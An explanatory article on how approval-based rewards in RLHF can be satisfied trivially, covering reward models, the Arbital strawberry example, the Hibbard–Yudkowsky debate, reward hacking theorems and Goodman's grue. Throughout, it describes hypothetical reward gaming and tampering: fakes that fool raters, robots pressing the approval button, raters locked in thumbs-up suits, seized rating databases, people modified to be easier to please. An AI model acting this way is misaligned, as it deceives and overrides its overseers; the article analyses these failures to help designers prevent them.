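# Rewards defined by human approval: how they are satisfied trivially and how to prevent it

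## What an approval-based reward is and what satisfies it trivially

An approval-based reward is a training signal for an AI system based on people's favourable judgements of its output. Developers use such rewards for tasks where they can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it, such as writing a clear summary or making a simulated robot do a backflip. The person who judges is the rater, and a second AI model can stand in for her. Approval is her recorded favourable judgement, which is distinct from the quality she is judging. The designers want her ratings to reflect a feature of the outcome, such as whether an answer is correct. But "the rater approves of it" also fits every rating by definition, whatever the outcome is like. A system satisfies the reward trivially when it scores through a property like this, which always matches the rater's response and so carries no information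 about the intended feature.

Someone writing or judging such a reward needs to list the properties that fit the ratings, decide which of them the learner should prefer, model what the rater can see, gather ratings that distinguish between those properties, choose what the rater approves and when, and test the result. No established protocol prescribes these steps in this order, which is used here to organize a scattered literature.

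### How ratings become a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that later actions bring higher rewards. The rule that picks an action in each situation is called the policy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates both with a thermostat. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise, and the policy turns the heater on or off based on the current temperature. At first the heater goes on and off at random. Over many trials, the policy changes until it heats the room when it is cold.

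No instrument measures whether an answer is helpful the way a thermometer measures temperature, so developers ask people to rate answers. But reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could rate. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a reward model, which learns from a limited number of ratings to predict approval, and used its predictions as the reward. They tested this on Atari games and simulated robots, with raters giving feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

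Three processes ran at the same time in those experiments. In the first, the policy acted and a standard learning algorithm adjusted it to raise the predicted reward. In the second, raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and said which they preferred, that the two were equally good, or that they could not compare them. The third repeatedly refitted the reward model to all the comparisons so far. Each comparison took a rater three to five seconds, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

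Choices between pairs are not yet scores. To get from one to the other, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It gives every item a hidden positive strength $p$ and takes the probability that a judge prefers A to B to be A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives the form that reward models use:

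$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same amount to every score changes no prediction. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

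Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training drives down) is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big)$$

and it shrinks as the chosen item's score rises above the other's. Real raters slip, even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however far apart the scores are. That correction treats mistakes as noise spread evenly over all pairs. A convincing fake produces mistakes that all lean the same way, and the fitted scores absorb them as though they were preferences.

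The last stage trains the policy against the fitted score. For a language model, with $x$ the prompt and $y$ the response, the usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the model that training started with, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to that model. Lambert explains that developers want this penalty because the score is at best a stand-in for the real objective, and a policy can over-optimise it. Optimisation pressure on the reward is how hard a system searches for high-scoring outputs. The penalty limits this pressure but adds no information about quality, which in these formulas comes only from the raters' choices.

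### A strawberry on a pedestal

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, describes a system whose task is to get a strawberry onto the pedestal in front of its webcam. One person, the placer, chooses objects and sets them in front of the camera. Another person, the rater, watches the scene and presses a button when she sees what looks like a strawberry on the pedestal. Each press marks the scene as a positive case. After training, the system can make its own objects, and the rater may still be at her button.

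Her rating is a press or no press, where Christiano's raters compared two clips, but the rest of the pipeline carries over: a model learns to predict presses, and its predictions become the reward. Between the fruit and the press lies a causal chain:

strawberry → strawberry on the pedestal → the rater sees it → she believes it is a strawberry → she presses the button

The designers want a strawberry on the pedestal, but the learner's reward comes from a rater pressing a button. Arbital describes two ways a capable system could get the button pressed without delivering a real strawberry. It could make a plastic strawberry realistic enough to fool the rater, or it could build a small robot to press the button itself. Adding a third person with an override button does not solve the problem, because the system could fool or bypass that person too.

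Four terms describe what a learner might pick up from the presses.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intended property | The feature of outcomes that the designers want the ratings to point at | There is a strawberry on the pedestal |
| Proxy property | A property that goes with the intended one in the training cases but can come apart from it | The object on the pedestal comes from a strawberry farm |
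| Downstream property | A property of a later link in the chain from the outcome to the recorded rating | The rater believes that she sees a strawberry |
| Disjunctive property | A property of the form "A or B" | The object is a strawberry or the rater takes it for one |

The rater's belief is a downstream property, but it also correlates with real strawberries as long as the placer uses no fakes, so it is a proxy property too. The disjunctive property is the hardest of the four to rule out because it includes every real strawberry and adds only the objects that fool the rater. If she presses whenever she takes something for a strawberry, it predicts her presses at least as well as "is a strawberry" does. Downstream properties can predict them even better because they also reflect her mistakes.

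### Two ways to end up with plastic

Suppose a plastic strawberry gets into the training set and the rater presses her button. The reward model has now learned from a false positive, and it may go on scoring plastic strawberries highly after she has left the room. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) gives a case where no rater makes a mistake. The training set contains happy people, rated high, and people suffering pointlessly, rated low. The simplest generalisation may be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, and a system that acts on it could build animatronic figures. Nobody thought to include such a figure with a low rating, because its worthlessness seemed too obvious.

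A system that can tell strawberries from plastic perfectly may still produce plastic if its reward is simply the press and a plastic copy earns the same press but is easier to make. In a footnote on rewards that a user controls through a signal, Soares makes the general point that a sufficiently intelligent system would behave as intended only until it could gain decisive control of the channel that delivers the reward.

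The two failures call for different remedies, but either can put the same plastic strawberry on the pedestal, so looking at the result won't show which one occurred. A mislearned property is a problem of evidence, so better-chosen ratings can help, such as a negative rating for a plastic strawberry that someone has cut open. More ratings of the same kind do little when approval itself is the target, because each one is another button press for the system to obtain.

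*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes a related distinction between reward gaming and reward tampering. Gaming exploits an error in the reward function. In the paper's example, researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new Atari agent against it, and the predicted reward rose while the true game score plummeted. Tampering interferes with the process that computes the reward, including the feedback that trains the reward model. The robot at the button is a clear example. A more accurate reward model can in principle fix gaming, but tampering may require protecting the hardware, the software and the feedback.

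### From smiles to reward models

This worry predates the pipeline. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) proposed making advanced machines love people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire this ability into more intelligent machines as their reinforcement, positive when people are happy and negative when they are not. Hibbard saw some of the dangers and warned against maximising average happiness, which might reward a machine for behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people.

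In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky asked in a draft chapter whether such a machine would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, thought the scenario contradicted itself because it needs a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky replied in his 2008 essay *Magical Categories* that telling two things apart is easy but does not determine which of them counts as a positive case. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65536}}$ ways of sorting them into smiles and everything else. Any realistic set of labelled photographs is consistent with an enormous number of those sortings, and the way the learner generalises determines which one it learns.

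The essay's second objection assumes that Hibbard has a perfect detector of human smiles. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful, it can fix a face in a permanent smile and copy it. The smiley faces come from a mislearned property, but here the machine has correctly learned a sign of happiness that is easier to manufacture than happiness itself, so Hibbard's reply about intelligence doesn't address this objection.

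Hibbard had meanwhile changed his proposal in a 2004 paper, so that human expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness, which comes close to an approval-based reward. Yudkowsky changed his example to match, replacing the smiley faces with tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" In *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to a mailing list, Hibbard (2006) replied that people largely agree on how to classify things, and that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as they do if agreement with people reinforces its learning. He also gave up hard-wiring the recogniser, so that the machine would keep learning. The appeal to consensus is a fair reply to the claim that a learner could settle on any concept at all, but it does not answer the speaker example, because it rewards the machine for getting human agreement.

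In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admits he was wrong because the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. This too is trivial satisfaction, since the system changes the person who judges instead of what she was meant to judge. Soares cites this note when he reports that Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw that leads to animatronic figures, but in it Hibbard still rejects the smiley-face argument and calls it moot.

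Reward modelling became a research programme with the 2018 paper by Leike and colleagues, then mostly at DeepMind. They separated learning what to achieve, which the reward model does, from learning how to achieve it, which the policy does. Their plan assumes that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Where an outcome is too hard for people to judge unaided, agents already trained on simpler tasks would help them judge it. The strawberry example is a problem for the second assumption, because buying a strawberry is easy, but telling it from a good plastic copy by sight may not be. Leike and colleagues wrote that whether better reward models can overcome gaming in practice was arguably one of the biggest open questions and possibly the approach's greatest weakness.

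*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the use of human feedback on language models back to this agenda. The first such work followed in 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern that ChatGPT used. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's developers trained its reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts and then trained the policy on about 31,000 prompts.

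In 2026 developers still train language models on ratings, mainly to shape style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and combine this with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Some still fit reward models with the 1952 Bradley–Terry formula. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model, built on a 72-billion-parameter language model, that its developers fitted to human preference pairs this way. They treat its score as a proxy for the quality of a response. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) covers both this kind of model and generative reward models, which write a critique of a response before scoring it. The preferences can also come from AI models. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) describes reward models as converting "human or AI preference signals" into rewards.

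## Listing the properties that fit the ratings

To find out what a learner could pick up from a set of ratings, a designer has to list the other properties that fit the ratings about as well as the intended one. A good way to start is to write out the causal chain that leads to a rating and look for a property at every link. Some of the alternatives will fit at least as well as the intended property no matter which ratings the designer collects.

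### A property for every link

The fullest version of Arbital's strawberry chain starts at the farm that grew the fruit and ends at the button press. Each link suggests a property that separates the cases where the button was pressed from the rest.

The chain in a working system has more links than these. The system receives only an image from its webcam, and Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* warns that a system which learns a pattern of pixels as its goal might achieve it by putting a picture in front of the camera. The chain also continues past the button, to the stored record of the press and the reward model's score.

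*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, an online dialogue, considers what a system might do if it pursued the rating process itself. It might arrange only what a camera would catch at a few places and times, so that a hypothetical rater would approve of the snapshots. It might lock the physical raters into mechanical suits that keep pressing the thumbs-up button. Or it might take over the rating software and fill the database with thumbs-up.

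Later links in the causal chain leading to a rating fit the ratings better because they also account for the rater's mistakes. In Arbital's example, the rater slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button that marks a scarf as a strawberry. Strawberries, farms and her psychology don't explain that press, so a learner trained only for accuracy would have to take into account that presses are more likely when there is a banana peel on the control-room floor.

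The argument holds beyond this example. Let $X$ be whether the object is a strawberry, $B$ whether the rater believes it is one, and $A$ whether she presses. Suppose that $X$ affects $A$ only through $B$:

$$P(A \mid X, B) = P(A \mid B)$$

Someone who knows both $X$ and $B$ can predict the press at least as well as someone who knows only $X$, because she can ignore $B$. Under the assumption, she can also ignore $X$ without predicting any worse. So the best prediction from the rater's belief is at least as good as the best prediction from whether the object is a strawberry. The press itself does at least as well as the belief, since it matches the label by definition. The reverse doesn't hold, because knowing whether the object is a strawberry doesn't tell anyone which objects will fool the rater or when the rater's hand will slip.

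This matters only for a learner that can represent the later links. Arbital points out that a system may understand strawberries during development and the rater's psychology only afterwards. The better-fitting property would then appear after the designers had finished checking.

Hiding the button from the learner is only limited help, because the learner can still predict presses from the object's appearance. Suppose the reward model receives only the webcam image. Its training loss is lowest when its output matches the probability of a press given that image. If a slight gloss marks the plastic fakes and the rater always presses for them, the model that best predicts presses gives glossy objects a high score. Arbital describes an extreme version, in which the learner uses properties of the object so complicated that they contain an implicit model of the rater. The learner could then use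 facts about the rater indirectly, even if the designer forbids it to use them.

### Experiments by the system

When the system tests two rival theories by acting on the world, the results favour the later link. It can put a plastic strawberry on the pedestal to test whether plastic counts, and the fooled rater presses the button. It can also press the button itself while she sees no strawberry, to test whether her opinion matters, and the event still registers as a positive case. In both experiments, the system has interfered with the channel through which it was supposed to learn what people meant.

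Reinforcement learning routinely runs experiments like these, because the system acts and then adjusts to the reward it gets. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* explains that when getting high ratings and achieving the intended outcome require different actions in training, a system gets more reward by pursuing the ratings.

Penalising obvious abuse doesn't show which property the system has learned. Suppose the trainers put it in a simulation where it could lock simulated raters into the thumbs-up suits, and the real raters give that behaviour a very bad score. A system that pursues the real raters' recorded approval will leave the simulated raters alone, and so will a system that has learned not to force people, so the ratings fit both properties equally well. Outside the simulation, only the system that pursues recorded approval has a reason to put the real raters in suits.

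One participant in the dialogue doubts that training would produce such a system, because a system has no detailed model of the rating process early on. It may first learn simpler lessons, such as not hurting people, and keep them. The other replies that the more general a system is, the more it relies on searching through a model of the world and the less on fixed habits. They don't resolve the disagreement. The causal-chain argument identifies the property that fits the ratings best, but whether a system learns it in a given training run is an empirical question.

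### A thousand labelled events

An example with numbers shows how much the rivals can differ. Suppose the training set contains 1,000 events.

| Event | Number | Strawberry? | Does the rater believe it is one? | Press? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real strawberry that she recognises | 490 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Real strawberry that she misses | 10 | Yes | No | No |
| Plastic fake that fools her | 15 | No | Yes | Yes |
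| Other object, and her hand slips | 5 | No | No | Yes |
| Other object | 480 | No | No | No |

A property makes an error whenever it is present without a press or absent with one. To compare errors with simplicity, minimum description length adds the bits it takes to describe a property to the bits it takes to list the exceptions, and prefers the smallest total. With $k$ errors in $n$ events, the list of exceptions takes about

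$$n\,H(k/n) \text{ bits, where } H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

This leaves out the ten or so bits that state the number of errors, which are the same for every property here.

| Property | Errors | Bits to list the errors |
|---|---|---|
| It is a strawberry | 30 | 194 |
| It is a strawberry and the button goes down | 20 | 141 |
| It is a strawberry or the rater takes it for one | 15 | 112 |
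| It is a strawberry or the button goes down | 10 | 81 |
| The rater believes it is a strawberry | 5 | 45 |
| The button goes down | 0 | 0 |

"Strawberry" has the longest list of exceptions. To make up the difference, its description would have to be at least 149 bits shorter than that of "the rater believes it is a strawberry" and 194 bits shorter than that of "the button goes down". Whether to choose between the properties by simplicity is a separate question.

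The margins grow with the data, because each event adds about 0.149 bits while the description of a property stays the same length. At 10,000 events with the same error rates, "strawberry" would have to be 1,490 bits simpler than "believed". If a model of the rater's beliefs took 10,000 bits more to describe than "strawberry" does, "believed" would make up the difference after about 67,000 events. Collecting more ratings of the same kind therefore strengthens the case for "believed".

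The growth comes mostly from errors that follow a pattern. "Believed" accounts for all ten missed strawberries and all fifteen fakes, leaving only the five slips unexplained. Yudkowsky claims, in a passage quoted in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". One participant gives the example of a day at a theme park, where queues take up 95% of the day but perhaps 30% of the memory of it. People rating such days from memory would repeatedly make the same kind of mistake. A learner that captures such a pattern uses bits to describe it once and saves bits each time it recurs.

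If the rater never made a mistake, all six properties would have zero errors. According to the dialogue, even perfect ratings would not settle whether a system ends up pursuing the real thing or the ratings. The two would match throughout training but could differ afterwards, so something other than fit, such as simplicity, would have to determine which one the system pursues.

### Why no rating counts against the disjunction alone

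"It is a strawberry or the button goes down" has an advantage over "it is a strawberry" that no choice of training cases can remove. Let $s = 1$ if the object is a strawberry and $a = 1$ if the rater approves, with 0 otherwise. The disjunctive property is

$$d = \max(s, a)$$

If $a = 1$, then $d = 1$, so the disjunction matches the rating. If $a = 0$, then $d = s$, so the disjunction can be wrong only when $s = 1$, in which case "strawberry" is wrong about the same event. Any rating that counts against the disjunction therefore also counts against the intended property. The same proof applies to "correct or approved" and "useful or approved" because it uses nothing specific to strawberries.

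In the example, the disjunction makes ten errors, all on strawberries that the rater missed. "Strawberry" makes the same ten errors and twenty more on the fakes and slips, which the disjunction gets right. Whenever the rater approves of something that lacks the intended property, the disjunction matches the rating and the intended property does not.

The version that includes the rater's belief, "it is a strawberry or the rater takes it for one", is slightly easier to refute. If she mistakes a plastic strawberry for a real one but forgets to press, the rating can count against this version alone. This doesn't happen in any of the thousand ratings.

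Ratings of carefully chosen objects can still rule out other rival properties. If the placer cuts open a plastic strawberry and the rater doesn't press the button, her rating counts against "it has the outline of a strawberry". But the rating fits "it is a strawberry or the rater approves of it", since the object is neither a strawberry nor approved.

Checking the labels moves the problem from the rater to the checker. Suppose a botanist inspects each object and her verdict replaces the press as the training label. The fifteen fakes now count against "a strawberry or the rater presses", because they fit that property but the botanist labels them negative. The proof then applies to "a strawberry or the botanist approves", which a system can still satisfy without a strawberry if it can fool the botanist.

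A learner that selects properties only by fit and description length wouldn't choose the disjunction if it could use "the button goes down" alone, which is shorter and has no errors. The disjunction is a greater risk for a learner that already has the concept of a strawberry and extends it to cover the exceptions. Adding "or the button goes down" saves a little over 113 bits, so it gives a net saving if describing the addition takes fewer bits than that.

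Some rival properties with the same protection are less dangerous. "It is a strawberry and the button goes down" also errs only where "strawberry" errs, because it is always right when the button isn't pressed and matches "strawberry" when the button is pressed. A system that pursued this property would have to deliver a real strawberry and get approval for it. The system might still pressure a rater who missed the fruit, but a plastic copy would not satisfy the property. A useful list therefore records both how well each property fits the ratings and what a system would bring about by pursuing it.

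### Explanations of the rater's behaviour

Another way to look for the intended property is to explain the rater's behaviour as a combination of what she wants and how well she pursues it. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour reveals little about either part. They assume the observer already knows the person's policy (her action in every situation), so more observations can't help.

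Their model has two parts. A reward function $R$ assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner $p$ turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and errors. A pair $(p, R)$ explains her policy $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true, because a planner can output $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. In the strawberry case, the rater might want strawberries, plastic or nothing at all, and some way of acting on each of these would lead to exactly the presses she makes.

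Mindermann and Armstrong construct three explanations that fit perfectly and teach nothing:

- The person values nothing, and her planner simply outputs her policy: $(p_\pi, 0)$.
- She always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and her reward is 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else: $(p_g, R_\pi)$.
- She always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and her reward is −1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else: $(-p_g, -R_\pi)$.

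The reward $R_\pi$ closely resembles "the rater approves of it". It matches her behaviour by construction, and would match equally well if she pressed for bricks. If she acts to maximise $R_\pi$, she never makes a mistake, because the right action is defined as the one she took, so even pressing for a plastic strawberry counts as what she wanted.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Take any pair $(p, R)$ that explains the policy, including the simplest one. A short program can run $p$ on $R$ to get $\pi$, wrap $\pi$ in a planner that ignores its input, and attach the zero reward. If those extra instructions take at most $c$ bits, then

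$$K(p_\pi, 0) \leq K(p, R) + c$$

where $K$ is the complexity. Similar programs build the other two explanations. All three are therefore within $c$ bits of the simplest possible explanation, in any programming language that can express these operations briefly.

The method also has trouble telling what the person wants from its opposite. If $-p$ is the planner that flips the sign of the reward before using $p$, then $-p(-R) = p(R)$. The pair $(-p, -R)$ therefore produces the same behaviour as $(p, R)$, and it takes only a few extra bits to describe. For example, a rater who wants strawberries and judges them well behaves like one who hates strawberries and always acts against her own wishes.

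Mindermann and Armstrong also conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the degenerate ones. Such an explanation has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is, for instance why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and with the order of the questions, and nobody has found a simple procedure for separating preferences from errors.

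These points make it likely that a reasonable explanation is long, but human behaviour is complicated too. The conjecture requires the reasonable explanation to be longer than the shortest program that produces the behaviour, and the arguments do not establish that it is. If the two were the same length, the degenerate explanations could be slightly longer than the reasonable one. The result about opposites does not depend on the conjecture.

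People nevertheless infer each other's preferences from behaviour and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what others probably want and what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption is that a rater who presses for plastic has made a mistake. The designer has to supply this assumption because it cannot be inferred from the presses alone.

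### When a proxy is safe to optimise

A designer might accept an imperfect reward if higher scores at least never meant worse results. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this a precise form. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total under the true reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected total under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains a pair $\pi, \pi'$ such that

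$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

The proxy and true rewards are unhackable if no pair of policies is reversed in this way. One reward may still rank two policies equally when the other does not.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point under the true reward. A proxy that gives points only for the attic and the bedroom never ranks one set of rooms above another that the true reward ranks higher. If the proxy gives points only for the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen together, which the true reward ranks higher. Whether the proxy is safe depends on what the designer leaves out and how much it is worth.

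That robot makes a fixed choice of rooms. Unhackable proxies are much rarer when a system can choose at random, as a language model does when it samples words. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies, then either it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value and so cannot guide learning.

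For example, suppose a system can deliver a strawberry, deliver a fake or do nothing, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. A careful rater approves every strawberry, half of the fakes and never an empty pedestal, so the expected approval is 1, 0.5 and 0. Approval doesn't reverse the order of any two of these choices, but it can reverse the order once a policy mixes them. A policy that delivers a strawberry 30% of the time and otherwise does nothing earns 0.3 in both true reward and expected approval. A policy that always delivers a fake earns a true reward of 0 but an expected approval of 0.5, so the rater's approval ranks it higher.

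The general proof is geometric. At each point in the space of policies, each reward has a direction in which its expected total rises fastest. If the two rewards' directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one total and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If the directions agree everywhere, the two rewards rank all policies the same way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses this argument to rederive the theorem. Skalse and colleagues instead rely on the fact that a policy's total is linear in how often it takes each action in each situation.

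Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds when it is restricted to the set of all policies within any fixed distance of the best one, or to the set of all policies that nearly always choose the same action in each situation.

When the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy can exist, meaning one that is not constant and does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. Skalse and colleagues gave a proof that one exists for any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found that this needs a further condition, which rules out sets whose action frequencies all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and the true reward is higher for one, a proxy that isn't constant must either give the same ranking or reverse it, and reversing it makes the proxy hackable.

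Skalse and colleagues note that their theorem covers only environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. It also requires a set of policies in which every small change to the action probabilities is available. A neural network with far fewer parameters than there are states cannot make every such change, so the theorem may not strictly apply to it. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets that don't meet this requirement, one that allows an unhackable proxy and one that does not.

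The definition is also very strict, because one reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the difference and however unlikely the system is to find it. It also covers cases where the proxy undervalues something very good, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily lead to hacking. They cite an experimental study in which optimising proxy rewards led to hacking in five of nine settings.

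Small reversals matter less if the proxy is close to the true reward everywhere. Suppose that $J_1$ and $J_2$ differ by at most $b$ for every policy. If some pair were reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ on both scales, adding the two gaps would give

$$[J_1(\pi') - J_2(\pi')] + [J_2(\pi) - J_1(\pi)] > 2\varepsilon$$

Each bracket is at most $b$, so $\varepsilon$ must be less than $b$. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies this step to errors in a system's model of its environment, but the algebra also works for rewards. A participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* makes the same point informally, saying that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere. The rater's approval fails this condition for the plastic strawberry, which is worth 0 but can earn a full point.

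Good average accuracy isn't enough either. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states a less strict definition of hackability, due to Laidlaw and colleagues. Under this definition, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

The thousand events meet this definition if they show what the reference policy produces. Half of the objects are real strawberries, and presses correlate with real strawberries at 0.94. But the rater presses for 98% of the real strawberries and all of the fakes, so the policy that gets the most presses delivers only fakes, and the true score falls from 0.5 under the reference policy to 0.

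Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. They recommend using such a reward to train a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment.

### A checklist of rivals

The designer of a new reward can write down at least one rival property of each type below. It helps to count each rival's errors on the existing ratings and describe what a system pursuing it would deliver.

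| Type of rival | In the strawberry example | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Cause or companion of the intended property | The object comes from a strawberry farm | Anything else that all the approved cases share |
| Sensor reading | The webcam shows an image of a strawberry | Ways to produce the reading without the object |
| Snapshot | The pedestal looks right when someone checks | Times and places that nobody observes |
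| Rater's belief | The rater thinks the object is a strawberry | Mistakes that she makes regularly |
| Appearance tuned to the rater | The object has whatever gloss and shape make her press | A description of the object that grows more complicated as ratings accumulate |
| Act of approval | Something presses the button | Ways to trigger approval without a judgement |
| Record or score | The database contains a press, or the reward model gives a high score | Access to the stored ratings, and errors in the reward model |
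| Disjunction | The object is a strawberry or the button goes down | Approved outcomes that lack the intended property |
| Approval tied to the training set-up | The real raters approve of how the system treats simulated ones | Differences between the people in training cases and the people who supply the reward |
| Degenerate explanation | The rater wants whatever she presses for, or the opposite of what she seems to want | Unstated assumptions about her goals and competence |

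## Deciding which properties the learner should prefer

Ratings alone can't lead a learner to pursue strawberries instead of approval, because approval fits the ratings at least as well. Any preference for strawberries has to come from a rule the designer adds or from tendencies the learner already has. Philosophers have long studied the similar question of why some properties that fit the evidence deserve more trust than others.

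One option is a property ontology, an account of which properties exist and which are more basic. A designer could use it to limit the properties available to a learner, or to rank them so that the learner prefers the higher of two that fit equally well. This would protect against contrived properties if they rank low, but the learner could still prefer approval unless it also ranks below the intended property.

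### Green and grue

The standard example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who published it in 1954. An object is grue if it is green and observed before some future time $t$, or if it is blue and not observed before $t$. Every emerald examined so far is green, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they give different colors for emeralds first examined after $t$. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties*, it would be rational to become confident that all emeralds are green but not that all are grue, though philosophers disagree about how to explain the difference.

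The same trick works on a reward. Suppose training ends at $t$. The property "it is a strawberry before $t$, or the button goes down after $t$" fits every training event exactly as well as "it is a strawberry" does, and more ratings before $t$ change nothing. Bayes' rule shows why. Evidence $e$ changes the odds between two hypotheses according to how probable each one made it:

$$\frac{P(h_1 \mid e)}{P(h_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(h_1)}{P(h_2)} \times \frac{P(e \mid h_1)}{P(e \mid h_2)}$$

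For green and grue, the last fraction equals 1 until $t$, so until then the learner's preference between them depends only on its starting odds. If it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of green, it has the same odds after seeing a million emeralds before $t$.

### Natural properties

David Lewis's 1983 paper *New Work for a Theory of Universals* gave an influential account of such preferences. In the broadest sense of the word, there is a property for every way of grouping things, however arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* quotes his complaint that such properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well". Almost all of them are irrelevant to what things cause.

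Lewis therefore singled out natural properties, which mark real similarity among the things that have them, whether or not people made those things. He called the most basic ones perfectly natural and looked to physics to find them. He required that there be "only just enough of them to characterize things completely and without redundancy" (quoted in Sider 2022, *Dasgupta's Detonation*). Other properties are natural to a degree, and one is more natural than another if its definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones is shorter and simpler. The ranking is supposed to be objective, so green would outrank grue even if intelligent life had never existed.

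Definition length is only a rough guide to how natural a property is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sider's worry that green and grue may both need infinitely long definitions in the language of physics, which would make them equally natural by that measure. A designer could still use naturalness to set the learner's starting probabilities. The philosophers Cian Dorr and John Hawthorne suggest that reasonable starting probabilities might be a weighted average of natural probability functions, with more weight on the more natural ones.

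Lewis also used naturalness to explain how people can misapply their own words, as the rater does when she presses for a plastic strawberry. He was answering Hilary Putnam, who considered the view that people fix the meanings of their words by putting forward sentences that must be true. On that view, "all cows are mammals" can be true even if "cow" refers to jelly beans, as long as "mammal" refers to something that includes jelly beans. When critics proposed further constraints, such as a causal connection between a word and what it refers to, Putnam could treat each one as another sentence that the odd interpretation had to make true.

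As Sider explains, Lewis replied that a correct interpretation must also assign natural properties to words, and that this is a condition on interpretations, not another sentence for them to make true. A speaker can then be wrong, because an interpretation on which she is sometimes mistaken may be better than a contrived one on which she never is.

Ratings raise the same difficulty. Any further rating, even one meant to convey "real strawberries only", is another button press for the learner to fit. Labels that favour natural properties are also just more data, so naturalness can help only if the designer builds it into how the learner generalises.

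### Disjunctive in which vocabulary?

*Goodman's new riddle of induction* sets out Goodman's argument that we can't exclude grue just because its definition contains an "or" and mentions a time, since the same can be true of green. Call an object bleen if it is blue and someone observes it before $t$, or if it is green and nobody does. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would need an "or" and a time to define green, as "grue and observed before $t$, or bleen and not observed before $t$".

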